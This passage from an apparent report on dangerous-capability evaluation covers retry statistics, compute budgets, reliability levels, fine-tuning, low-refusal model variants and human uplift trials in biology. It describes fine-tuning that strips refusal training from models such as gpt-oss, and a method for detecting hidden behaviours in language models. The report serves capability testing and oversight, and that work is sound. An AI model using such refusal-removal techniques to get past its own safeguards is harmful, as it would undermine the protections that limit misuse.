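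Suppose a descriptor allows three attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.343, or about 0.66.

But AISI didn't know that p was 0.3. It observed three successes in ten attempts, and the true probability could be higher or lower. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), give an estimator that uses the observed results directly. For c successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in k is

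1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ten attempts contain 120 different groups of three. In 35 of these groups, all three attempts are failures, so the other 85 contain at least one success, and 85/120 is about 0.71.

The first formula gives a lower figure because using the observed rate is equivalent to drawing three times from the ten attempts and returning each one before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn two or three times, leaving fewer than three different attempts in the group. Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently underestimates the chance of success, whereas the second formula is correct on average.

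| Attempts allowed (k) | First formula, with p = 0.3 | Second formula, with 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a weakness of the second formula. There were only seven failures, so any eight of the recorded attempts must include a success, but eight new attempts might all fail. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator needs independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

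The small number of attempts matters more here than the choice of formula. With three successes in ten, an exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in three attempts could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. More runs would narrow this range. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that reduces the expense by continuing to run tests where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. These extra runs are for measuring p, so they don't increase the number of attempts the descriptor allows.

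The formulas also apply to one task at a time. Suppose half the tasks in a test have p = 0.6 and the other half are impossible for the model. The average chance of success within three attempts is 0.47, not the 0.66 obtained by applying the formula to the average success rate of 0.3, because retries can't help with the impossible tasks. Testers should calculate the chance for each task and then average the results.

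### When retries should count

Retries are useful only if someone can recognise a success. An attacker who has taken over a network knows the attack worked, but a novice who asks a model for ten versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which one is right, so the extra versions may help little.

In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, telling the model whether each answer was correct had a large effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the second figure is generous because it counts any correct answer the model submitted, including one it later abandoned. Counting only the first or last answer lowered results on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

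Repeated attempts also help only if a failed attempt doesn't prevent later ones from succeeding. AISI's network simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt could lead the defender to change the passwords and repair the flaw. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that current systems leave warning signals when they attack defended targets.

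To see how much this matters, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and that half of all failures alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of continuing after an attempt is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance of success within three attempts is

0.3 + (0.35 × 0.3) + (0.35² × 0.3) ≈ 0.44

This is well below the 0.66 that applies when failures have no consequences.

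Attackers who can fail without serious consequences can make up for a weaker model by retrying. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step simulation of the same kind once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, whose developers don't release their weights, completed it six or seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, nine independent attempts would give it a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by a leading model. Under a descriptor that permits only one attempt, the models would be rated far apart, which is right for attacks on a closely watched target but wrong when an attacker can try thousands of poorly defended ones.

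### How a budget changed a result in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of retries because a computer can check a finished proof and a failed attempt wastes only time and money. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can verify. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

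A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
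| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Suppose a descriptor read "can solve important open problems in mathematics" and set the cut score at 5% of this set. Astra would fall short with its official score of 2 in 68 (2.9%) but would pass with the 5 in 68 (7.4%) it reached when extra attempts were counted. Epoch doesn't treat the second figure as a benchmark score, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol and some problems received more than others.

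The larger budget per attempt probably mattered more than the retries. Every recorded solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so those attempts would have failed under the official limit. Astra solved the other two problems every time it tried. Its success rate evidently varied enormously between problems, so a retry formula that used one average p for all the problems would be badly wrong.

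The money limit also mattered much more than the time limit. All 66 of Astra's unsuccessful official attempts reached the $300 limit without a verified proof, and its two successful attempts took 15 and 16 hours. The official score is therefore a lower bound on what Astra could do with more money. But solving more problems could be expensive. The official run cost about $10,000 per solution, compared with about $44,000 for all attempts together.

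Prices nearly changed the official score as well. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the runs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts stopped at a nominal $300 had really cost $545 to $572. During this run, Astra disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405, and Epoch excluded the solution when it recalculated the costs. If Astra's prices had been 26% lower, the same run with the same tokens would have counted, and the official score would have been three problems.

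Adamczewski and Bloom admit that this correction isn't perfect. A display showed Astra its remaining budget, but it still showed about $140 left when Astra had actually spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if the display had been correct. The same problem affects any curve that testers derive from long runs, because a model with a limit of 50 million tokens may not use the first 5 million as it would if 5 million were the limit.

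By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, according to its web page (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Required reliability

A descriptor has to state the required success rate separately from the budget, because the success rate is part of the level itself and the budget is not. The rate chosen can matter a lot. On the same tasks, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% chance of success, but only about 27 minutes for an 80% chance.

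METR gets these horizons by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^γ)

where γ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a γ of about 0.58, which gives the model roughly a 71% chance on a one-hour task. So the statement "can complete software tasks that take a professional an hour" is true if the descriptor requires 50% reliability and false if it requires 80%.

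The required reliability may affect estimates of current capability more than estimates of how fast it is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability.

Reliability and attempts need to be stated together, because allowing more attempts lowers the success rate required in each. For a chance r of at least one success in k independent attempts, a system needs

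p ≥ 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k)

If attempts are independent, a model with an 80% chance of succeeding at least once needs a per-attempt success rate of 0.80 with one attempt, 0.42 with three and 0.15 with ten. Mythos Preview's observed rate of 0.3 on The Last Ones would be too low with three attempts but high enough with five.

When every task must succeed, the chance of overall success falls with each added task. A system that completes each task with probability 0.8 has only a 33% chance of completing all of five independent tasks. A threshold for an AI that replaces employees should therefore require higher reliability per task than a threshold for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

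### Units for the cap

Tokens, money and time are all reasonable units for a budget, but capping one does not determine the others. The meaning of each cap also changes as AI gets cheaper and faster.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness | What happens as prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Easy to record and repeat | Tokens differ in price and content between models | The score stays the same, but the cap falls further below what people can afford |
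| Money | Matches an actor's resources | Depends on a provider's prices | The same cap buys more tokens, so an unchanged model may reach the level |
| Time | Suits tasks with a deadline | Depends on computing speed and the number of parallel copies | Little direct change, unless cheaper computing lets users run more copies |
| Human-equivalent cost | Suits claims about replacing workers | Depends on which workers and which wages | The allowance buys more tokens, and it also changes with wages |
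| Share of a company's compute | Suits AI research inside a company | Outsiders rarely know the total | The allowance grows as the company adds computing power |

Anyone who sets a token cap has to specify which tokens count. Agents often resend much of the conversation with every call, so an agent that makes 100 calls with an average input of 50,000 tokens processes 5 million input tokens, even if it writes only 100,000. It would exceed a cap of 1 million total tokens but stay far below a cap of 1 million output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues specify that they count input, output and reasoning tokens together, which is clearer than writing only "tokens".

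Money is a better unit for misuse thresholds because it describes what an attacker can afford, but a result measured under a fixed budget goes out of date as prices change. If token prices halved every year, the same budget would buy eight times as many tokens after three years. In AISI's illustration, where each doubling adds about 5.4 points, an unchanged model would gain 16 points, enough to take it from 40% to above a 50% cut score. A misuse threshold ought to reflect this change because the danger would have grown. A result under a money cap should therefore include the date, the prices and the token count so that others can recalculate it.

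Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too low for the model to finish, falls as the budget increases, and rises again when the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success as a guide to how much to spend.

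Cost per success works well as a measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but it can mislead in other cases. Suppose a short attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a long one costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. The short attempt has the lower cost per success, at $20 compared with $33. Five short attempts cost the same as one long attempt and give a 41% chance of at least one success, compared with 30%. But if the first failure alerts the defender and prevents a retry, the attacker has only a 10% chance with a short attempt, so the long one is the better choice.

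Time limits suit threats with a deadline, such as an attack that must finish before a company installs a security update. But they control computation poorly. A model that produces 50 tokens a second can write 180,000 in an hour, while one that produces 200 can write 720,000. Running 20 copies in parallel would multiply either figure by 20 within the same time limit.

A human-equivalent cap sets the budget at what a person would charge for the same work. If a security expert earned $100 an hour, an AI system's budget for the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would be $2,000. At $25 an hour, it would be $500. Google DeepMind's cost condition for AI research has the advantage of naming a comparison group, the company's own teams.

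The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" milestone in the forecasts behind its *AI 2027* scenario. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and the agents must, on average, complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The 5% share prevents a company from reaching the milestone with a system that uses so much compute that too little is left for research. It also means that a company could reach the milestone by buying more chips, without improving the model.

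## Fine-tuning, refusal training and specialised data

Fine-tuning produces a different model, unlike a bigger budget or a better scaffold. Developers keep several versions of the same model, so a descriptor that refers to "the model" could mean any of them.

### Five readings of "the model"

A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The result, perhaps after more adjustments, is the released version. For safety tests, the developer may also prepare a low-refusal variant that answers almost everything. Someone may fine-tune the model for one field or connect it to data that few people have.

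In the invented example below, a biology test has cut scores of 40% for Moderate, 60% for High and 75% for Critical.

| Version tested | Score | Level | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | Below Moderate | Often continues the question instead of answering it |
| Released version | 45% | Moderate | Declines a quarter of the questions |
| Low-refusal variant | 62% | High | Answers nearly every question |
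| Version fine-tuned for biology | 77% | Critical | Has had extra training on relevant material |
| Version with restricted data | Unknown | Unknown | The tester can't get the data |

A base model has had no refusal training, so with a good prompt it may do better than the released version on questions that the released version declines to answer.

### How refusals lower a score

A tester who marks refusals as wrong answers is measuring the model's willingness as well as its ability. If a model answers a share s of the questions correctly and refuses a share f, its score without refusals would lie somewhere between s and s + f. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, the score would be

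s / (1 − f)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect a score. One of the company's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% with refusals marked wrong and 83.8% with refusals and evasive answers marked right. Leaving those questions out gives 65/81.2, or about 80%, almost exactly the threshold. Harding and Sharadin's definition supports leaving them out, but the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Marking them right, as OpenAI does, gives a cautious upper bound. Testing a low-refusal variant of the model lets evaluators measure performance on these questions instead of assuming it.

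Testers have another reason to use such variants. A company uses the level to decide which safeguards a model needs, and refusal training is itself a safeguard. If refusals could lower a model's level below High, the company might conclude that the model didn't need the refusal training that had produced the lower level.

A low-refusal variant is useful only if preparing it doesn't damage the model's other abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that their variant refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

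The released version still needs testing, because its score shows what an ordinary user can get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, since either set alone can mislead. It finds that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

### How much fine-tuning adds

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI are unusually explicit about who does the fine-tuning in their study of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can train an existing one much further. The researchers acted as the attacker and used OpenAI's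 own training methods to produce one version of the model for biology and another for cybersecurity.

On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the expert baseline of about 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version still fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. The rise from zero is therefore a poor measure of how much biology the model learned.

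In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, so there was nothing to gain from removing refusals. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version scored 0% on simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers also tried other methods, including imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions, but none added more than four percentage points.

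They suggest this was because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. More hacking practice did little about those failures. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning for cybersecurity is generally ineffective, though. The researchers acknowledge that their data were limited and contained no real-world zero-days, and that their tools were simple. GPT-6 Cyber's gains over Astra also suggest that such training can help.

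METR (2025) reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR had asked OpenAI to state the attacker's compute, expertise and data, and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did at least part of both. It didn't publish the scores that would count as High, although it told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance. Outsiders can therefore compare the fine-tuned versions with other models, but can't check them against the thresholds for High.

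Even the comparison with other models involves different variants, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This makes their finding that gpt-oss adds little extra risk more conservative, but it would be a problem for anyone using the same scores to rank the models.

### Tying fine-tuning to access

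The main argument for making the test depend on access is that nobody can fine-tune a model without some access to its parameters. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and anyone with the money and skill can train the model further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that tests of open models should cover a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. If customers can fine-tune a closed model only through an API, the company controls how much they train it and can screen their data, so the tester should work within the same limits. If outsiders can't fine-tune the model at all, a fine-tuned score measures capabilities they can't obtain.

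A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do whatever the user of an open model can, including fine-tune it. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and that they rely on security to keep extremists from getting the weights. The post questions those security claims. A descriptor that excludes fine-tuning because the weights are secure should therefore specify which attackers they are secure against. Weights that are safe from a small criminal group may not be safe from a foreign intelligence service, which would have a very different training budget.

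In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that companies underestimate the risks when they don't test versions fine-tuned for a specific dangerous task. At the time, he found that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that there was limited public evidence it was carrying them out. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022 was surprised that task-specific fine-tuning still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

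Another commenter replied that when a company releases a model, its most capable version doesn't exist yet, because people go on building better scaffolds and specialised versions. Adler mostly agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have a specialised version internally and don't appear to test that either. His objection seems right, since the difficulty of predicting future versions doesn't justify failing to test one the company already has.

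An internal version of a model can be dangerous even if outside attackers can't use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing and using powerful models inside a company can endanger the public, and recommends earlier testing. An employee could misuse an internal model, and a model that speeds up AI research does so whether or not anyone outside the company can buy it. The access rule can cover these risks if "access" includes the developer's own staff. Testers would then test the versions that staff already use and any version that outsiders could realistically make.

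### What OpenAI's recent system cards report

OpenAI's cards for its open and closed models follow roughly this pattern.

| Model and test | Version tested | Fine-tuned for the test? | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025, first round | Default gpt-oss-120b | No | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, 2025, second round | Versions trained for biology and cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI, with SecureBio for some biology tests |
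| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026, biology | Two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version | Not stated | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026, cybersecurity | Early-access version | Not stated | AISI |

OpenAI found that the default gpt-oss model was below its indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the tests of the fine-tuned versions.

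OpenAI has also had to decide when a model derived from one it has already tested needs new tests. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. Because the extra training included no biology or cybersecurity data, OpenAI applied the earlier worst-case results to the new models. This is sensible when the earlier tests used much more aggressive training than the derived model received. It would be riskier if the new training had improved general skills such as planning, which were the main weakness in the cyber tests.

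OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists scaffolding and prompting among its elicitation methods and notes that more fine-tuning could bring out more capability. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The card also reports results for a "railfree" version, which presumably refuses less, although the card doesn't define the term. For several benchmarks, the card gives only the strongest configuration's score, so readers can't tell which version produced it. On a test of reproducing published biological AI models, the railfree version scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. Some of the three-point gain may come from comparing different variants.

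### Restricted assets

A tester with enough money can fine-tune a model, but can't get the restricted assets that produce asset gain, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws, with money alone. Goemans and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That result doesn't concern classified data, so it shows only that the right data can have a very large effect.

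Few actors have such assets, which limits who could benefit from them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies work with national security authorities to build tests that include these assets. They warn that the results would be hard to generalise because each asset is unusual. For example, a test with one agency's collection of software flaws wouldn't show what a model could do with another's.

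Developers also have unusual resources. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI used its own training software and internal biology datasets, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. A developer's test can therefore elicit more capability than a novice could, but still less than a state could.

Most testers should limit their claim. A descriptor can cover what a model does with public data and commercially available tools. A low score can then support a finding that the capability is absent under those conditions, but not that it is absent for a government with its own data. If a threshold is meant to cover states, an authority that has the relevant asset needs to run the test, or the company should report that part of the claim as untested.

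### Where eliciting ends and training begins

With enough training, a tester could give a weak model skills it never had. In that case, a high score after fine-tuning shows what the training achieved and may be weak evidence of what the original model could do. Anyone who allows fine-tuning in a condition set therefore has to decide how much training still counts as elicitation. Researchers have proposed several ways to set this limit.

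Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look at what the model could already produce. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within the model's practical reach more likely, and creates one if it extends that reach. They show that when training rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its starting point, the best achievable result is

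q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and q is its probability after training. R is the reward, β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This training multiplies the original probabilities. If the base model gives a good answer a thousandth as often as its usual bad one, the good answer becomes more common than the bad one once its reward advantage exceeds about 6.9β, because ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A test score could then jump even though the model could already produce the good answer. But if the original probability is practically zero, no realistic reward will make the answer common.

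Whether a task counts as within a base model's reach depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, as Li and Liu acknowledge. A model that solves a task once in every 1,000 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 10,000. The same fine-tuning would therefore appear to create the capability if the limit were 100 attempts, but to elicit an existing one if it were 10,000.

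Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what the model absorbs from its training data. They start from the problem that a hidden capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits. Suppose the error falls from 2 bits to 0.5 over 1,000 examples. If it stays at 2 for the first 20 examples and then drops at once, the total is 30 bits. If it falls steadily throughout, the total is about 750. The first pattern suggests that the model needed only a hint, and the second that it had a lot to learn.

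Even a sudden improvement can have another cause. Donoway and colleagues note that learning the answer format produces an early effect unrelated to the capability, and that a single example can sometimes resolve much of the uncertainty about the underlying rule. The measure is also continuous, so someone has to choose how many bits count as teaching.

A more direct experiment restricts how much of the model can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains only a random fraction of the parameters and divides the resulting score by the score after training all of them. The hypothesis is that this ratio will be higher for a model that already has the behaviour. If a suspect model scored 40 with limited training and 50 with full training, its ratio would be 0.8. A similar model without the behaviour might score 15 and 50, for a ratio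 of 0.3. The method was designed for hidden behaviours. Using it for dangerous capabilities would require comparison models of similar size that are known to lack the capability, and these may be hard to find at the frontier.

The practical alternative is to fix a training budget without determining what the training did. Anthropic's abandoned 1% rule did this, and the gpt-oss study does it by assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Any such limit excludes some cases. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published the new weights for others to use.

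A training budget is the better choice for misuse thresholds. If an attacker spends $2 million training an open model and obtains a weapon design, the harm is the same whether the training revealed a skill or taught it. The descriptor should state the permitted spending, the data and the starting version of the model, and testers should report how the score changed during training.

The distinction between eliciting a capability and creating one matters more when outsiders can't train the model. After release, a new prompt or scaffold might bring out a capability the model already has, but probably not one that needs extensive teaching. For such a model, a small amount of fine-tuning is a useful check for capabilities that other methods may have missed, but a high score after heavy training is weak evidence that the released model meets the level.

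## Human participants and comparison groups in uplift thresholds

Many capability thresholds describe what a person can do with a model's help. Testing such a threshold takes participants, whose background, training and time can change the result just as a token budget can. Researchers measure the help as uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a model compared with a stated baseline without it. The standard method is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to one of two groups, or arms. One arm has the model and the other doesn't. If P₁ is the success rate with the model and P₀ the success rate without it, the uplift is

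U = P₁ − P₀

Many studies report the ratio R = P₁/P₀ instead. In the invented figures below, every row concerns the same model.

| Participants | Success with the model | Comparison arm | Success without the model | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, brief instruction | 30% | Internet without AI | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Novices, brief instruction | 30% | Internet with AI search | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |
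| Novices, a month's practice with the model | 45% | Internet without AI | 10% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Professionals | 85% | Internet without AI | 80% | 5 points | 1.1 |

Adding AI search to the comparison arm cuts the uplift from 20 points to 5, even though the novices with the model do no worse. A month's practice raises the uplift to 35 points. If a threshold requires "significant uplift" without describing both arms, a study could produce any of these results.

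*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison use AI. It also finds that organisations disagree about what "uplift" means. In 2024, OpenAI used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI defines a novice in its High biology threshold as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which sets a minimum but no maximum. The definition covers a second-year biology student and, read literally, a professor of virology. OpenAI clearly means people closer to the student, since it mentions experts separately, but a graduate who has spent a summer in a laboratory might or might not count as a novice.

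Other companies group people differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording of six firms. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled actors, medium-skilled actors, such as those with a scientific or technical education, and experts with PhD-level training. OpenAI's novice is closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled actor than to its low-skilled actor. A trial that recruited only humanities students would therefore provide little evidence about OpenAI's threshold, and the same is true of a trial with only engineers for Microsoft's low-skilled threshold.

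None of the six firms' thresholds specifies how good the person is at using AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Whether a novice can do a task with the model could therefore change in that time, even if the model and the novice's knowledge of biology stayed the same.

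Researchers also can't recruit the people a misuse threshold is about, so students and professionals stand in for them. A paid participant may give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives can dramatically affect how participants perform.

### Baselines from 2021 and 2024

OpenAI's High biology threshold fixes the baseline at the tools of 2021, which prevents what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and three successive models raise this to 15%, 25% and 35%. If testers compare each model with the best tools available just before its release, each shows an uplift of 10 points and none looks alarming. Against the 2021 baseline, the uplifts are 10, 20 and 30 points. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues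 interviewed called the danger of a moving baseline a "boiling frog" problem.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because the measured uplift includes help that people can already get elsewhere. If a free rival also gives novices a 35% success rate, releasing the third model adds nothing, yet its measured uplift is still 30 points. OpenAI keeps the 2021 comparison for deciding the level, but may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce any such change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. This is sensible because the level then measures capability, and other developers' releases affect only the decision about safeguards.

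Reproducing the tools of 2021 is harder. Testers can block chatbots on today's internet, but its pages include material written since 2021, some of it by AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that AI in search engines also makes it harder to keep AI out of the comparison arm. An archive of 2021 web pages would be closer to the stated baseline, though it would lack a working search engine and many videos. With either method, participants may have learned their science from a chatbot before the trial. These differences probably help the comparison arm, so a trial conducted now would tend to understate uplift relative to 2021.

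The High threshold for self-improvement requires help equivalent to a mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Its baseline is stranger because it is the researchers themselves in 2024. A direct test would need three arms: researchers with 2024 tools alone, researchers with 2024 tools and a human assistant, and researchers with the current model. The model would meet the threshold if the researchers using it did at least as well as those with human assistants.

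OpenAI could presumably restore the software and models it used in 2024, but its researchers have since gained experience and got used to handing work to AI. Comparing today's output with records from 2024 would be easier, but the company's projects, staff and computing power have also changed, and the comparison would attribute the effects of those changes to the model. The threshold also doesn't specify whether the 2024 baseline includes the AI tools that researchers were already using that year.

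### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical biology laboratory, which shows how much the choice of participants and comparison group matters. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, with safe substitutes for dangerous materials. One arm had internet access with AI tools blocked, and the other had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Staff scored the results without knowing which arm each participant was in.

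The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the model arm, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The model arm did have higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of participants reached the step in the model arm than in the comparison arm.

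The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that the models gave no help, though it is better evidence that they didn't help enormously. The researchers planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished in either arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a descriptor counted a doubling as significant, the trial would not settle whether the models reached the level, since the pooled interval includes 2. If the descriptor required a threefold gain on a typical task, the result would support placing these models below the level, under the trial's conditions.

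### Conditions that limit the result

The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues also gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in August, so the result applies to a changing set of products. They caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk. It also can't support a claim that a 2026 model is below the threshold.

All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to arms. Even so, 40% of those in the model arm never uploaded an image, and some barely used the models. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because hands-on skills are easier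 to learn by watching. Longer training or a better interface might have changed the result even with the same models.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. More time could widen or narrow the gap between the arms. In the cell-growing task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. A shorter trial might have found a larger difference there, while a longer one might have let the internet arm catch up. On the hardest tasks, which few people finished, more time might have revealed a benefit from AI.

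The comparison arm had the internet of 2025 without AI, which differs from both OpenAI's 2021 baseline and what an ordinary person now has. Four of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The study barred all participants from using communication tools, whereas a real novice might ask an expert.

The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and its materials. This makes success easier in both arms than it would be outside the trial, and it means the trial can't measure whether a model might help people obtain a laboratory or materials. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the related point that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

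### What a target descriptor for uplift has to fix

A target descriptor for uplift needs to specify who the participants are, how much instruction they get in using the model, the duration, the comparison arm, the outcome and the size of difference that counts. The table compares two thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in May 2025, with the choices Hong and colleagues had to make.

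| Element | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Basic relevant technical background | Basic scientific or technical background | At most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience |
| Instruction in using the model | Not specified | Not specified | Four hours |
| Duration | Not specified | Up to one year | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Comparison arm | Tools of 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | Internet of 2025, AI blocked |
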